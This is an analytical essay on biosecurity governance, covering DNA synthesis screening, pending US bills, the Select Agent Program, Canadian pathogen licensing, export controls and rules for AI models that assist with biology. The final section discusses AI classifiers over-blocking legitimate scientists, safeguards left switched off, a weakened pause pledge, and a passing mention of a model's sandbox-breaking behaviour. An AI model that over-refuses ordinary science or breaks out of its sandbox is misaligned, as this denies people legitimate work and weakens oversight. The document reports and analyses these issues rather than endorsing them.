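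Screening protects the public but doesn't change the DNA the customer receives, so an ordinary buyer has no selfish reason to pay for it. A researcher in a hurry might even prefer a supplier that skips it. Each company would therefore do better by dropping its checks, even if the scandal after an attack would hurt the whole industry. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reports that many American suppliers screen voluntarily, while some in the United States and many abroad skip screening to save money.

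Falling prices make the problem worse. Gronvall told KBIA that genes get steadily cheaper while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, because a highly paid employee has to investigate each suspicious match. Invented figures can illustrate the effect. In the earlier example, a company with 100,000 orders had about 1,000 flags to investigate. If each investigation takes $150 of staff time, the company spends $150,000, or $1.50 per order. That adds 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $300 order, which few customers would notice. If the price falls to $30, the same $1.50 is 5 per cent, which could be most of the profit.

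A funding condition gives some customers a reason to choose a supplier that screens, but it may also split the market. Companies with many university customers will get certified and will probably screen everyone, since running two systems is a nuisance. NTI points out that nothing requires them to screen everyone, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. According to NTI, NSTM-6 acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip safeguards. NSTM-6 also asks agencies to apply the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but provides no means of achieving this. The horsepox project would still fall outside the rule because its money was private and its laboratory was in Canada.

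The suppliers' case for mandatory screening also serves their interests. A large company that already has screening staff loses little from a mandate, whereas a newcomer would have to pay for screening before making its first sale. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks of American policy. The risk here seems manageable, because free screening tools already exist, including one from an international organisation that NTI helped to set up, and a small supplier has fewer flagged orders to investigate. But an expensive certification procedure could shut out small firms without making anyone safer.

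### The bills in Congress

The Securing Gene Synthesis Act was the first bill to propose mandatory standards, according to ARI (2026). Five Republicans and five Democrats, led by Representative Julia Brownley, later signed a letter urging the White House to make screening mandatory.

The main Senate bill is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which Republican Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026 with Democrat Amy Klobuchar as the other leading sponsor. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) summarizes its main provisions. The Secretary of Commerce would have to require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. NIST would run a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools and flexible rules. The government would also have to review all federal biosecurity powers, plan how to fill the gaps,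 and begin carrying out the plan within existing law.

The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. It appears to be the bill that ChinaTalk describes as narrower than the Senate's and attributes to August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat.

Neither bill had become law by 12 November. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. NTI evidently no longer expects a law this year, since it asks the sponsors to merge the two texts and pass the result early in the next Congress. It wants the law to cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, including their sales to foreign customers, whether or not the buyer has federal money. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years.

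Unlike NSTM-6, a statute would cover suppliers and buyers that have no connection with federal grants, and could not simply be withdrawn by a later president. Statutes are harder to correct, however, and the technical requirements have already changed several times. Congress could solve this by setting the duty to screen in law and letting officials update the technical rules without new legislation, an approach that ARI proposed in 2025 and NTI's timetable reflects.

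California has considered Assembly Bill 1864, which would impose similar requirements within the state. No such duty seems to be in force yet, since NTI wrote in November that nothing requires a supplier to screen its private customers. Gammack credits California for acting but argues that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

### Suppliers outside the United States

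A US-only rule leaves out much of the industry. According to ChinaTalk, China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers. That figure counts companies rather than orders, so it is a poor guide to how much DNA they sell, but a malicious customer would need only one of them.

Hopkins compares American policy with similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission went further in December 2025 by including screening duties in its proposed Biotech Act. The duties will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member governments agree on a text, but ARI described the legislation as "must-pass", which would give the screening provisions a better chance of becoming law than they would have alone. New Zealand does not appear to have a binding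 duty in force either.

The international standard ISO 20688-2, available since 2024, deals mainly with the quality of synthetic genes but also sets requirements for screening. Companies adopt it voluntarily and face no penalty if they don't. Because the standard is the same everywhere, a government or a large customer can require it without writing a new one. Hopkins recommends aligning American rules with ISO standards for this reason.

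Hopkins also thinks American rules could spread without a treaty. A foreign company that wants to sell to federally funded laboratories will have to meet the American standard, and may then find it simpler to screen all its orders. Gronvall complains that NSTM-6 applies only in the United States. Each is right about a different kind of supplier. A European firm that earns much of its income from American universities will probably comply, but a Chinese firm that sells to Chinese laboratories can ignore the policy.

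ChinaTalk therefore proposes putting screening on the agenda of the AI talks between the United States and China. It argues that the measure is narrow, relatively easy to verify and requires neither side to give up anything important. Easy verification is plausible if the promise is to pass a law, since anyone can read the law. Checking whether Chinese suppliers screen orders would be harder, and American officials can't yet do that for American suppliers.

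### The June letter

On 3 June 2026 a large group of researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published an appeal for mandatory screening, which Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the appeal, lists the best-known signatories in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, several Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

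The signatories asked Congress to act in its current session and to set one national standard. They put unusual weight on keeping records, arguing that people are less likely to misuse synthetic DNA if they know their orders can be traced. Even if screening software misses a dangerous order, a record may still lead investigators to the buyer, and that prospect may deter some people from ordering. But records would do little to deter someone who expects to die or wants credit for an attack.

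Such broad agreement is rare in this field, and it is significant that the companies that would bear the costs signed. The AI companies gave up much less because, as ChinaTalk notes, the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers and adds little to the cost of AI development. A good screening system would also make an AI developer's failure less serious if its chatbot or design tool helped somebody plan an attack. The signatures of AI executives are therefore weaker evidence for the proposal than those of the suppliers, though the executives' interest in it does not make it wrong.

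### Cost, delay and privacy

The rules burden buyers as well as suppliers. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomes NSTM-6 but expects it to create an enormous amount of work for university biosafety officers. Because one careless purchase can endanger a whole university's funding, many institutions will probably route all DNA orders through a central office. Most researchers will be bothered more often by the extra paperwork than by a flagged sequence.

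Screening causes little delay overall because software clears most orders automatically. The delays fall mainly on researchers who study dangerous pathogens, including those developing vaccines and treatments. A supplier could reduce these delays by keeping a record of customers it has already verified, but it would then scrutinize insiders less, because they have good credentials.

Privacy matters to companies because an unpublished sequence may be the basis of a drug worth billions. NSTM-6 requires suppliers to keep records for eight years and to share flagged orders with federal authorities. An archive of who ordered which hazardous sequence would also be valuable to a thief. SecureDNA, a nonprofit that Esvelt helped to found, protects some of this information by screening orders in encrypted form, so the people running the service never see the sequence. But encryption can't protect a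 flagged customer's privacy, because someone has to look at the order to decide whether it is legitimate.

### How much screening can achieve

The more basic objection is that screening may prevent little. There is no well-documented public case in which it stopped an attack. This is weak evidence against screening, because attempts are extremely rare, suppliers seldom publish their refusals, and nobody can count the people who never placed an order because they expected questions. But without such cases, the argument for screening rests on reasoning about how an attacker would behave, with hardly any data to test it.

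Aum Shinrikyo's avoidance of legitimate suppliers offers a little support for the idea that screening can deter attackers. A modern group that avoided DNA suppliers for fear of leaving a trail would also have to find another way, so screening would have helped even if it flagged no orders. How much it helped would depend on how good the alternative was. Gronvall worries that rules focused on synthesis don't cover other ways of altering an organism. She supports screening but calls it one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccine development, hospital preparedness and other defences that work whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate.

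The case for requiring every supplier to run the existing checks seems strong. Most of the American industry already screens, the software exists, and an honest customer usually loses no more than a few minutes. Extending the requirement to the remaining suppliers would cost far less than setting up the system did, and a malicious buyer would look for those suppliers. The case for much stricter checks is weaker, because each extra false alarm takes up a biologist's time and there is little evidence on how many attacks the stricter checks would prevent.

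Screening applies only to people who buy DNA, so it can't stop someone who already has a dangerous organism. A supplier can refuse a suspicious customer, but only governments have the power to search the customer's laboratory or make an arrest.

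## Licences, criminal law and export controls

A statute can require a licence from anyone who keeps a dangerous organism, authorise inspections of their freezers, and make violations punishable by imprisonment. It applies even to people who never joined a voluntary scheme or took a grant. But inspectors visit only the laboratories they know about, and courts can convict people only of offences that exist in law.

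In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, bought plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection, an organisation that supplies microbes to laboratories. Owning the bacteria was legal under American law at the time, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misrepresenting his laboratory to the seller. He received 18 months' probation.

### Crimes of purpose and crimes of possession

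Congress had banned biological weapons five years earlier to carry out American duties under the BWC. Anyone who develops or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon can go to prison for life, and a British law of 1974 sets the same maximum. The offence depends on purpose, so possessing an agent may be lawful for vaccine research but criminal if the owner means to use it as a weapon. A prosecutor therefore has to prove what the owner intended, and Harris said he was interested in defence.

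After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress added two offences that are easier to prove because neither requires showing that the owner meant to hurt anyone. One is possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, which carries up to ten years in prison. The other is possessing an agent on an official list without registering, which carries up to five.

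Criminal law can prevent an attack if the police learn of the plan in time. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made the poison ricin, after a foreign intelligence service noticed his online purchases. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Many of the known prosecutions involve ricin, which doesn't spread from person to person, so they are weak evidence of how well the police would detect work on a contagious agent.

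### The Select Agent Program, step by step

The registration offence covers pathogens and toxins listed by the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US agriculture department run together. Officials have judged each of these "select agents" a potentially severe threat to people, animals or plants. The list includes anthrax, Ebola, smallpox, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease.

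Officials choose agents for the human-health list by weighing how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. They may also consider factors such as the danger to children. By law they must review the list at least every two years, according to CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024).

An institution that wants to hold a listed agent applies to register, naming the agents, the staff who will have access, the work and the rooms. Inspectors visit before the Federal Select Agent Program issues a certificate, which the institution must normally renew every three years. At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered, according to the program's latest annual report, of which 36 per cent were academic and 17 per cent commercial. Approval can be slow, and one application approved in 2024 dated from 2019.

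Everyone who will have access needs clearance from the FBI. The FBI searches electronic records for facts that disqualify a person by law, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had clearance. The FBI disqualified 18 people that year, and the four who appealed all lost.

The program made 196 inspections in 2024, nearly one for every registered institution, and inspectors may arrive unannounced. An institution with serious problems can agree to a corrective plan. If it can't or won't fix them, the program can suspend or revoke its registration, refer it for a fine, or report possible crimes to the FBI. This approach comes closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid than anything else in dual-use biology, because officials deal with the same laboratories for years and can escalate to severe sanctions.

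They rarely use those sanctions. In 2024 one more institution entered a corrective plan, one was referred to investigators over its inventory records, and none lost its registration, even temporarily. The program takes the small number of problems as evidence that most institutions comply. It could also reflect lenient inspectors, but institutions do seem willing to report embarrassing mistakes. That year they reported no thefts and nine losses of listed agents, eight of them explained by faulty record-keeping. The program says that since it began in 2003, no worker in a registered laboratory has died from this research and no illnesses have been reported among the public.

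Unregistered laboratories accounted for 190 of the 273 releases reported in 2024. They are mainly hospital and diagnostic laboratories, which may discover a listed agent in a patient's sample after staff have handled it. They also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up, none of whom fell ill. Unregistered laboratories must report any listed agent they find and then destroy it, transfer it to a registered institution or register themselves, but nobody inspects them under the program beforehand.

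Listed agents are also sometimes found in facilities that didn't know they had them. CDC has recorded at least 100 such discoveries at unregistered facilities since 2003, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), Learn Laws' summary of a federal notice. Some samples belonged to scientists who had left, and others had outdated names on their labels. In the best-known case, in 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the NIH campus found vials of smallpox that had apparently been there since the 1950s. CDC now proposes a separate form for reporting discoveries, which would produce better data, but only on samples that someone happens to find.

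### The anthrax letters and the insider problem

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. At the time, federal rules covered the shipment of listed agents between laboratories, a control Congress had introduced in 1996 after the Harris case. A laboratory that kept anthrax without shipping it did not have to tell anyone. Investigators therefore had no complete register of possible sources of the powder and had to compile one. Congress filled that gap in 2002 by requiring registration and FBI clearance.

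The new rules were much less suited to someone like Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI eventually blamed for the attacks. He had no criminal conviction, had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory for two decades and had helped the FBI with its scientific inquiries. The FBI's records check cleared him, and he continued to work with dangerous pathogens at the laboratory until late 2007, more than four years after FBI clearance became compulsory.

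In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists who had studied Ivins's medical records concluded that his history should have disqualified him from such work, and that the Army could have discovered it before hiring him. That same year a National Academies committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove that the anthrax came from his flask. The panel's lesson about vetting therefore depends partly on the disputed conclusion that Ivins was responsible. But the anthrax was a known laboratory strain, so an insider was always a plausible suspect.

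President Obama responded in 2010 with an executive order that created a "Tier 1" of agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. About half of registered institutions hold a Tier 1 agent. Since 2012, these institutions have had to assess whether each person is suitable before granting access, and then keep watching for worrying behaviour. These checks can reveal things that a criminal record cannot, but they rely on colleagues to report one another and may deter a troubled scientist from seeking treatment. The order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, acknowledged concern that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research.

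### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a foul smell and a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory with vials labelled as dangerous pathogens, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026). The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, had moved his business there from Fresno, where a customer's lawsuit had led to a court-ordered inspection.

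In May 2026 a federal jury convicted Zhu of selling millions of dollars' worth of faulty COVID-19 tests. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* lists counts of fraud, distributing defective and mislabelled medical devices, and lying to the Food and Drug Administration, none of which concerns the pathogens. He faces up to 31 years in prison, but ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reports that an August postponement allowed him to seek a new trial. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports a further delay in October. State officials were still removing material from the warehouse on 9 November, almost four years after the officer noticed the hose, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

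Three decades after Harris, prosecutors in the Reedley case again relied on fraud charges. The United States has federal rules on importing pathogens, protecting workers and testing patients' samples, but it has no general licence for keeping dangerous microbes. A private laboratory without grants can hold many organisms that cause serious disease without registering, provided they are not on the select agent list. CDC relied on the labels in Reedley and found no sign of a listed agent. A congressional committee later criticised it for not testing the samples, and said that one freezer had been labelled "Ebola".

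Nobody has shown that Zhu intended to make a weapon, and a company in the testing business might have had an ordinary use for some of the samples. The case is more troubling as evidence of how such laboratories are detected. A building code officer found the first laboratory by its smell. Investigators learned of a second, in a Las Vegas house linked to Zhu, in early 2026 from someone who had worked there.

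### How Canada licenses private laboratories

Canada's Parliament passed the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act in 2009, partly because the earlier rules applied only to laboratories that imported pathogens. The Act came fully into force in December 2015. Anyone who works with or stores a human pathogen above the lowest risk group needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, whether the laboratory belongs to a university, a company or a hobbyist. Patient samples in their natural state are exempt. Staff need a security clearance only to work with the agents most open to misuse. Penalties start with fines and rise to ten years in prison for someone who deliberately releases a pathogen and endangers the public.

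The Act sorts pathogens into risk groups by the danger they pose to an infected individual and to the public. Its schedules list many examples, but an unlisted organism that meets the definition of a risk group also belongs to that group. Applicants who plan to do research must also explain how they will manage its risks, including misuse.

A Canadian-style licence requirement might not have kept Zhu from opening his laboratory. He gave federal officials a false name, so he would probably have lied on an application too. But a supplier could have asked for his licence before shipping, and once the officer found the vials, prosecutors could have charged him with working without one. They would not have needed to prove that he had a listed agent or a bad purpose, or that he had lied to customers.

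A licence also does not settle whether an experiment is wise. Licensing officials look mainly at who holds a pathogen and how safely, so a well-run laboratory can satisfy them while doing work that many outsiders think should never happen. Canada's Act, for example, was fully in force when the Alberta team recreated horsepox.

Such a law would cost more in the United States, which has far more laboratories. Many of them handle only common bacteria that cause food poisoning or skin infections, and fully inspecting each one would waste money. Requiring these laboratories only to register, and inspecting only laboratories with more dangerous organisms, would close most of the gap at a tolerable cost.

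### The Australia Group

Most large exporting countries control the export of pathogens separately from their possession, so a licence to keep a pathogen does not entitle its holder to send it abroad. Their export control lists come largely from the Australia Group, which began in 1985 after investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly from materials bought legally in other countries. Members added biological items in the early 1990s. The group's members now include 42 countries and the European Union, but it has no treaty, inspectors or formal penalties.

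The Australia Group's rules become binding in stages. Members first agree by consensus to put an item on a common list. Each government then adds the item to its own export law, except in the European Union, where a single regulation does this for every member state. A company that wants to sell the item abroad must apply for a licence, and officials examine the buyer, the destination and the stated use. If one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, who have promised to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. In the United States, someone who wilfully exports a listed item without a licence can face up to 20 years in prison.

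The lists bind exporters but not the governments that agreed on them. Because the group is informal, it can revise its lists at an ordinary meeting without asking dozens of parliaments to ratify an amendment. Members accept this informality partly because they are few and broadly trust one another. Such trust would be hard to maintain in a body open to every country.

China and Russia are not members of the Australia Group. Iran and other non-members have long complained that mostly wealthy supplier countries decide what poorer countries may buy. Members reply that they refuse few licences. Even if that is true, the number of refusals probably understates the effect of the controls, because some buyers in countries under suspicion probably never place an order and some sellers probably never answer their enquiries.

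Export control lists cover equipment, such as large fermenters, as well as organisms. The Select Agent Program does not cover equipment, so a machine that needs a licence to leave the United States may be sold or given away freely within the country. The federal government has itself sold lab equipment, and CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’* covers a report highly critical of such sales.

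### When publishing counts as exporting

Export controls also cover technology, meaning the information needed to make or use a listed item. In 2012, Ron Fouchier wanted to publish his H5N1 ferret experiments in *Science*, an American journal. H5N1 was on the European list, so the Dutch government told him he needed a licence to send the final manuscript out of the European Union. He applied under protest and got the licence in April. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, then went to court to argue that he had never needed one.

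The European regulation exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled that neither exemption applied. It held that the work was not basic research because it had a practical aim. It also held that the paper's contents were not yet public because, although the paper built on published studies, it contained new methods and findings.

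An exemption for information that is already public can never protect the first publication of a result, because every original paper contains something new. American rules avoid this problem by exempting most research results that scientists intend to publish. Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin published its paper in the British journal *Nature* without a dispute of this kind.

In 2015 an appeal court set aside the Dutch ruling on procedural grounds, since Fouchier already had his licence, and did not decide whether publishing the paper was an export. The regulation's broad wording favours the government, because sending technology abroad electronically counts as an export and a journal reaches every country. But export licensing relies on officials judging a particular buyer, and a published paper has none, so they must decide whether the whole world may read it.

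Deciding whether a paper may be published is a decision about censorship, and a trade ministry is poorly placed to make it. Fouchier had described his main results at a conference before he applied for an export licence. Licensing makes more sense for a private transfer of detailed know-how to a foreign laboratory, where officials can ask who the recipient is. If a government wants power over publication, it should create that power openly, with scientific advice and a right of appeal, and use it before the experiment begins.

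### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

The case of Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, involved both criminal law and export controls. In January 2003 he told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents arrived, and Butler then signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials. He later withdrew the statement, saying the agents had pressured him into it. Nobody has publicly established what happened to the vials.

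Prosecutors brought 69 charges against him. The jury acquitted him of lying about the vials and of smuggling plague into the country, but convicted him on 47 counts. Most of these concerned money from drug companies that he had not shared properly with the university. Three were for sending plague samples to colleagues in Tanzania without an export licence and with a misleading label. He served about two years in prison and gave up his medical licence.

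Many scientists thought that the government had punished a respected colleague for a paperwork offence, and that it had added the financial charges to secure a conviction. Before the trial, the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine had warned the attorney general that the case might drive researchers out of the field. Prosecutors could answer that a plague expert knows why parcels need accurate labels, and that the jurors found the financial charges proven.

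The best evidence on whether the new laws drove scientists away is mixed. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues published a study of papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002. The number of papers and authors grew, largely because biodefence funding had risen enormously. But researchers came and went faster than in a comparison field, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much public money. The study could not show how much of this was due to fear of prosecution, the cost of locks, forms and inspections, or the usual waste when a budget grows quickly.

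Safety specialists worry more about the effect on honest reporting. Butler's legal troubles began when he reported a loss, and a scientist who remembers this may decide not to report one. Institutions reported nine losses in 2024, which suggests that people still come forward, at least where inspectors are likely to check the inventory. Under criminal law, people who report in good faith risk prison as well as their funding, so protecting them matters even more than it does under grant terms, although such protection would not have covered Butler's parcel to Tanzania.

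### Lists, properties and purposes

Laws can identify dangerous work by the name of the agent, by its properties or by the purpose of the person who has it.

| Basis of control | Example | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named agents | Select Agent Program | Anyone can look up whether the rule applies | Dangerous agents that are not on the list |
| Properties | Canada's risk groups | Covers new and unnamed organisms | Experts may disagree about borderline cases |
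| Purpose | Criminal ban on weapons | Leaves honest work alone | Intention is hard to prove before an attack |

Lists go out of date when they keep agents that no longer need such strict control or omit dangerous ones. *Brucella*, a group of bacteria that mainly infect livestock, was on the select agent list even though it rarely spreads between people, responds to antibiotics and kills only 1 to 2 per cent of untreated patients. When CDC asked for views in 2020, 286 commenters wanted the species that infects cattle removed so that research on better vaccines and tests could go ahead. CDC proposed removing three *Brucella* species in January 2024, and the revision that removed them, reproduced by FR Tracker, took effect in January 2025. The law requires a review every two years, but this one took almost five. Adding a dangerous agent that is missing from the list could take as long.

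US grant policy has moved from relying on lists towards judging research by its possible consequences, but criminal law has not, partly for reasons of fairness. If it is unclear whether a grant rule covers a project, the funder can decide before it pays, and the applicant risks only money. Someone facing five years in prison should have been able to find out in advance what was illegal, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague to make that possible. A law that names "anthrax" is clearly specific enough, but one that covers "an organism that could do significant harm to society" might not be.

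Most of these systems combine lists with case-by-case judgement. The Select Agent Program requires prior approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as giving a listed agent drug resistance that it would not acquire naturally. In 2024 it received two requests that met its definitions and approved both. Australia Group members can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they suspect that the buyer wants it for a weapon. Canada's agency publishes a database of risk groups for thousands of organisms, so most laboratories can look up an organism's group and only unusual cases need expert judgement.

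Canada's approach seems the best model for licensing. The law covers organisms based on their properties, and a public database gives laboratories fair notice of which ones are covered. The most serious crimes are better defined by purpose, because a life sentence should depend on proof of intent.

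## Rules for AI models that can help with biology

Licences and export controls work because a dangerous organism is a physical thing that an inspector or customs officer can look for. An AI model is a computer file that people anywhere in the world can use for advice. Governments and companies have written separate rules for AI, but nearly all of these rules cover only one of the two kinds of model that matter in biology.

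Frontier models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Only a few companies can afford to build them, and most run the models on their own servers, so they can monitor and refuse requests. Biological design tools, which propose new proteins or genomes, often cost much less to build. University groups make many of them and publish them for anyone to download.

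A frontier model can help a novice learn some of what specialists know, while a design tool mostly helps specialists do more. The best evidence so far is about novices.

### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to teach themselves basic virology techniques. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. The tasks stood in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

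Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success, or more than doubled it.

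The trial was too small to determine whether AI made a difference. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The results make a very large effect unlikely for those users and those models, but they do not rule out a smaller one. The laboratory was also fully equipped, so the trial did not test whether people could obtain the materials and set up a place to use them.

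AI helped far more in a study of computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Most participants said safeguards caused them little difficulty.

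Both studies used models from mid-2025, so the models' age cannot explain the large difference in their results. The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, suggests that bad advice was also to blame. It examined the AI group's chats and notebooks for one task, choosing pieces of DNA and joining them. The original trial had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical stage. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong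 pieces and then used them. Only 29 people tried a combination and a method that could have worked, and 41 per cent of them succeeded, compared with the 21 per cent implied by the original count. The models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

The 41 per cent is probably an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most skilled at lab work. Even among them, more than half failed. SecureBio also supplies much of the evidence for greater concern. Its staff took part in Zhang's study, and *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), published on its website, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The reanalysis still makes the trial less reassuring, because better models could remove the part of the difficulty that came from bad advice.

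No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This estimate is rough at best, because a group of experts and forecasters had earlier expected 27 per cent of the AI group in the original trial to finish, about five times the true figure.

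### What developers find in their own models

AI companies test their newer models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic compares its models with thresholds, levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. The higher of its two biology thresholds, CB-2, concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2.

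The company reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card on an exercise in which teams used the model on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

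thezvi agrees with the verdict but wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold. Without a published answer, outsiders cannot tell whether the model passed comfortably or narrowly. Anthropic can also change the threshold itself. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, list an update to the threshold for novel weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a measure that no longer fits, but a series of passes means less if the pass mark has moved. Outside testers reduce this problem somewhat. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR were among those that tested the underlying model before its release.

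In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发 专家：知识门槛正在降低* reports five cases, all involving researchers outside the United States. They included work on making human viruses more transmissible and toxins more lethal.

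Anthropic has not shown that any of the five wanted a weapon, and some may have been doing dual-use research that a university committee would review and perhaps approve. The cases show that a company can sometimes notice worrying work that no supplier or funder has flagged. The company can close an account, but it has no authority to search a laboratory.

### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

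The voluntary rules are mainly company safety frameworks, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have. In its framework, a company names the dangers it will test for, sets thresholds, and says what safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them. For biology, these safeguards usually include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan a conversation and block hazardous requests. They also usually include tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. Anthropic applied such measures to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

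A framework of this kind binds only the company that wrote it, and the company can change it. Anthropic once promised in its framework to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

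The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may lose ground to a less careful rival, the same problem that makes scientific moratoria fragile. But companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners when competition is close, so the new version removes the promise when outsiders would most want it.

Anthropic has still chosen to slow down since then, postponing the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The company wanted time to better protect its models' weights and to improve its standards for keeping models' behaviour in line with their developers' intentions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay shows that a company will sometimes delay its work for safety, but nobody could have compelled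 Anthropic to do so.

Safeguards that exist on paper may also not be running. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its bioweapon classifiers were off, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Contractors are presumably easier to identify than members of the public, so the lapse may have done no harm. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the lapse voluntarily, but it took most of a year to correct it, and outsiders would have had little chance of discovering it.

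Classifiers that are in use have the same problem as DNA screening, because almost everyone they stop is innocent. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that its Fable 5 model blocked by about 85 per cent, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Help Net Security reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40 per cent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in early testing. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that the earlier ones turned away many scientists for no benefit.

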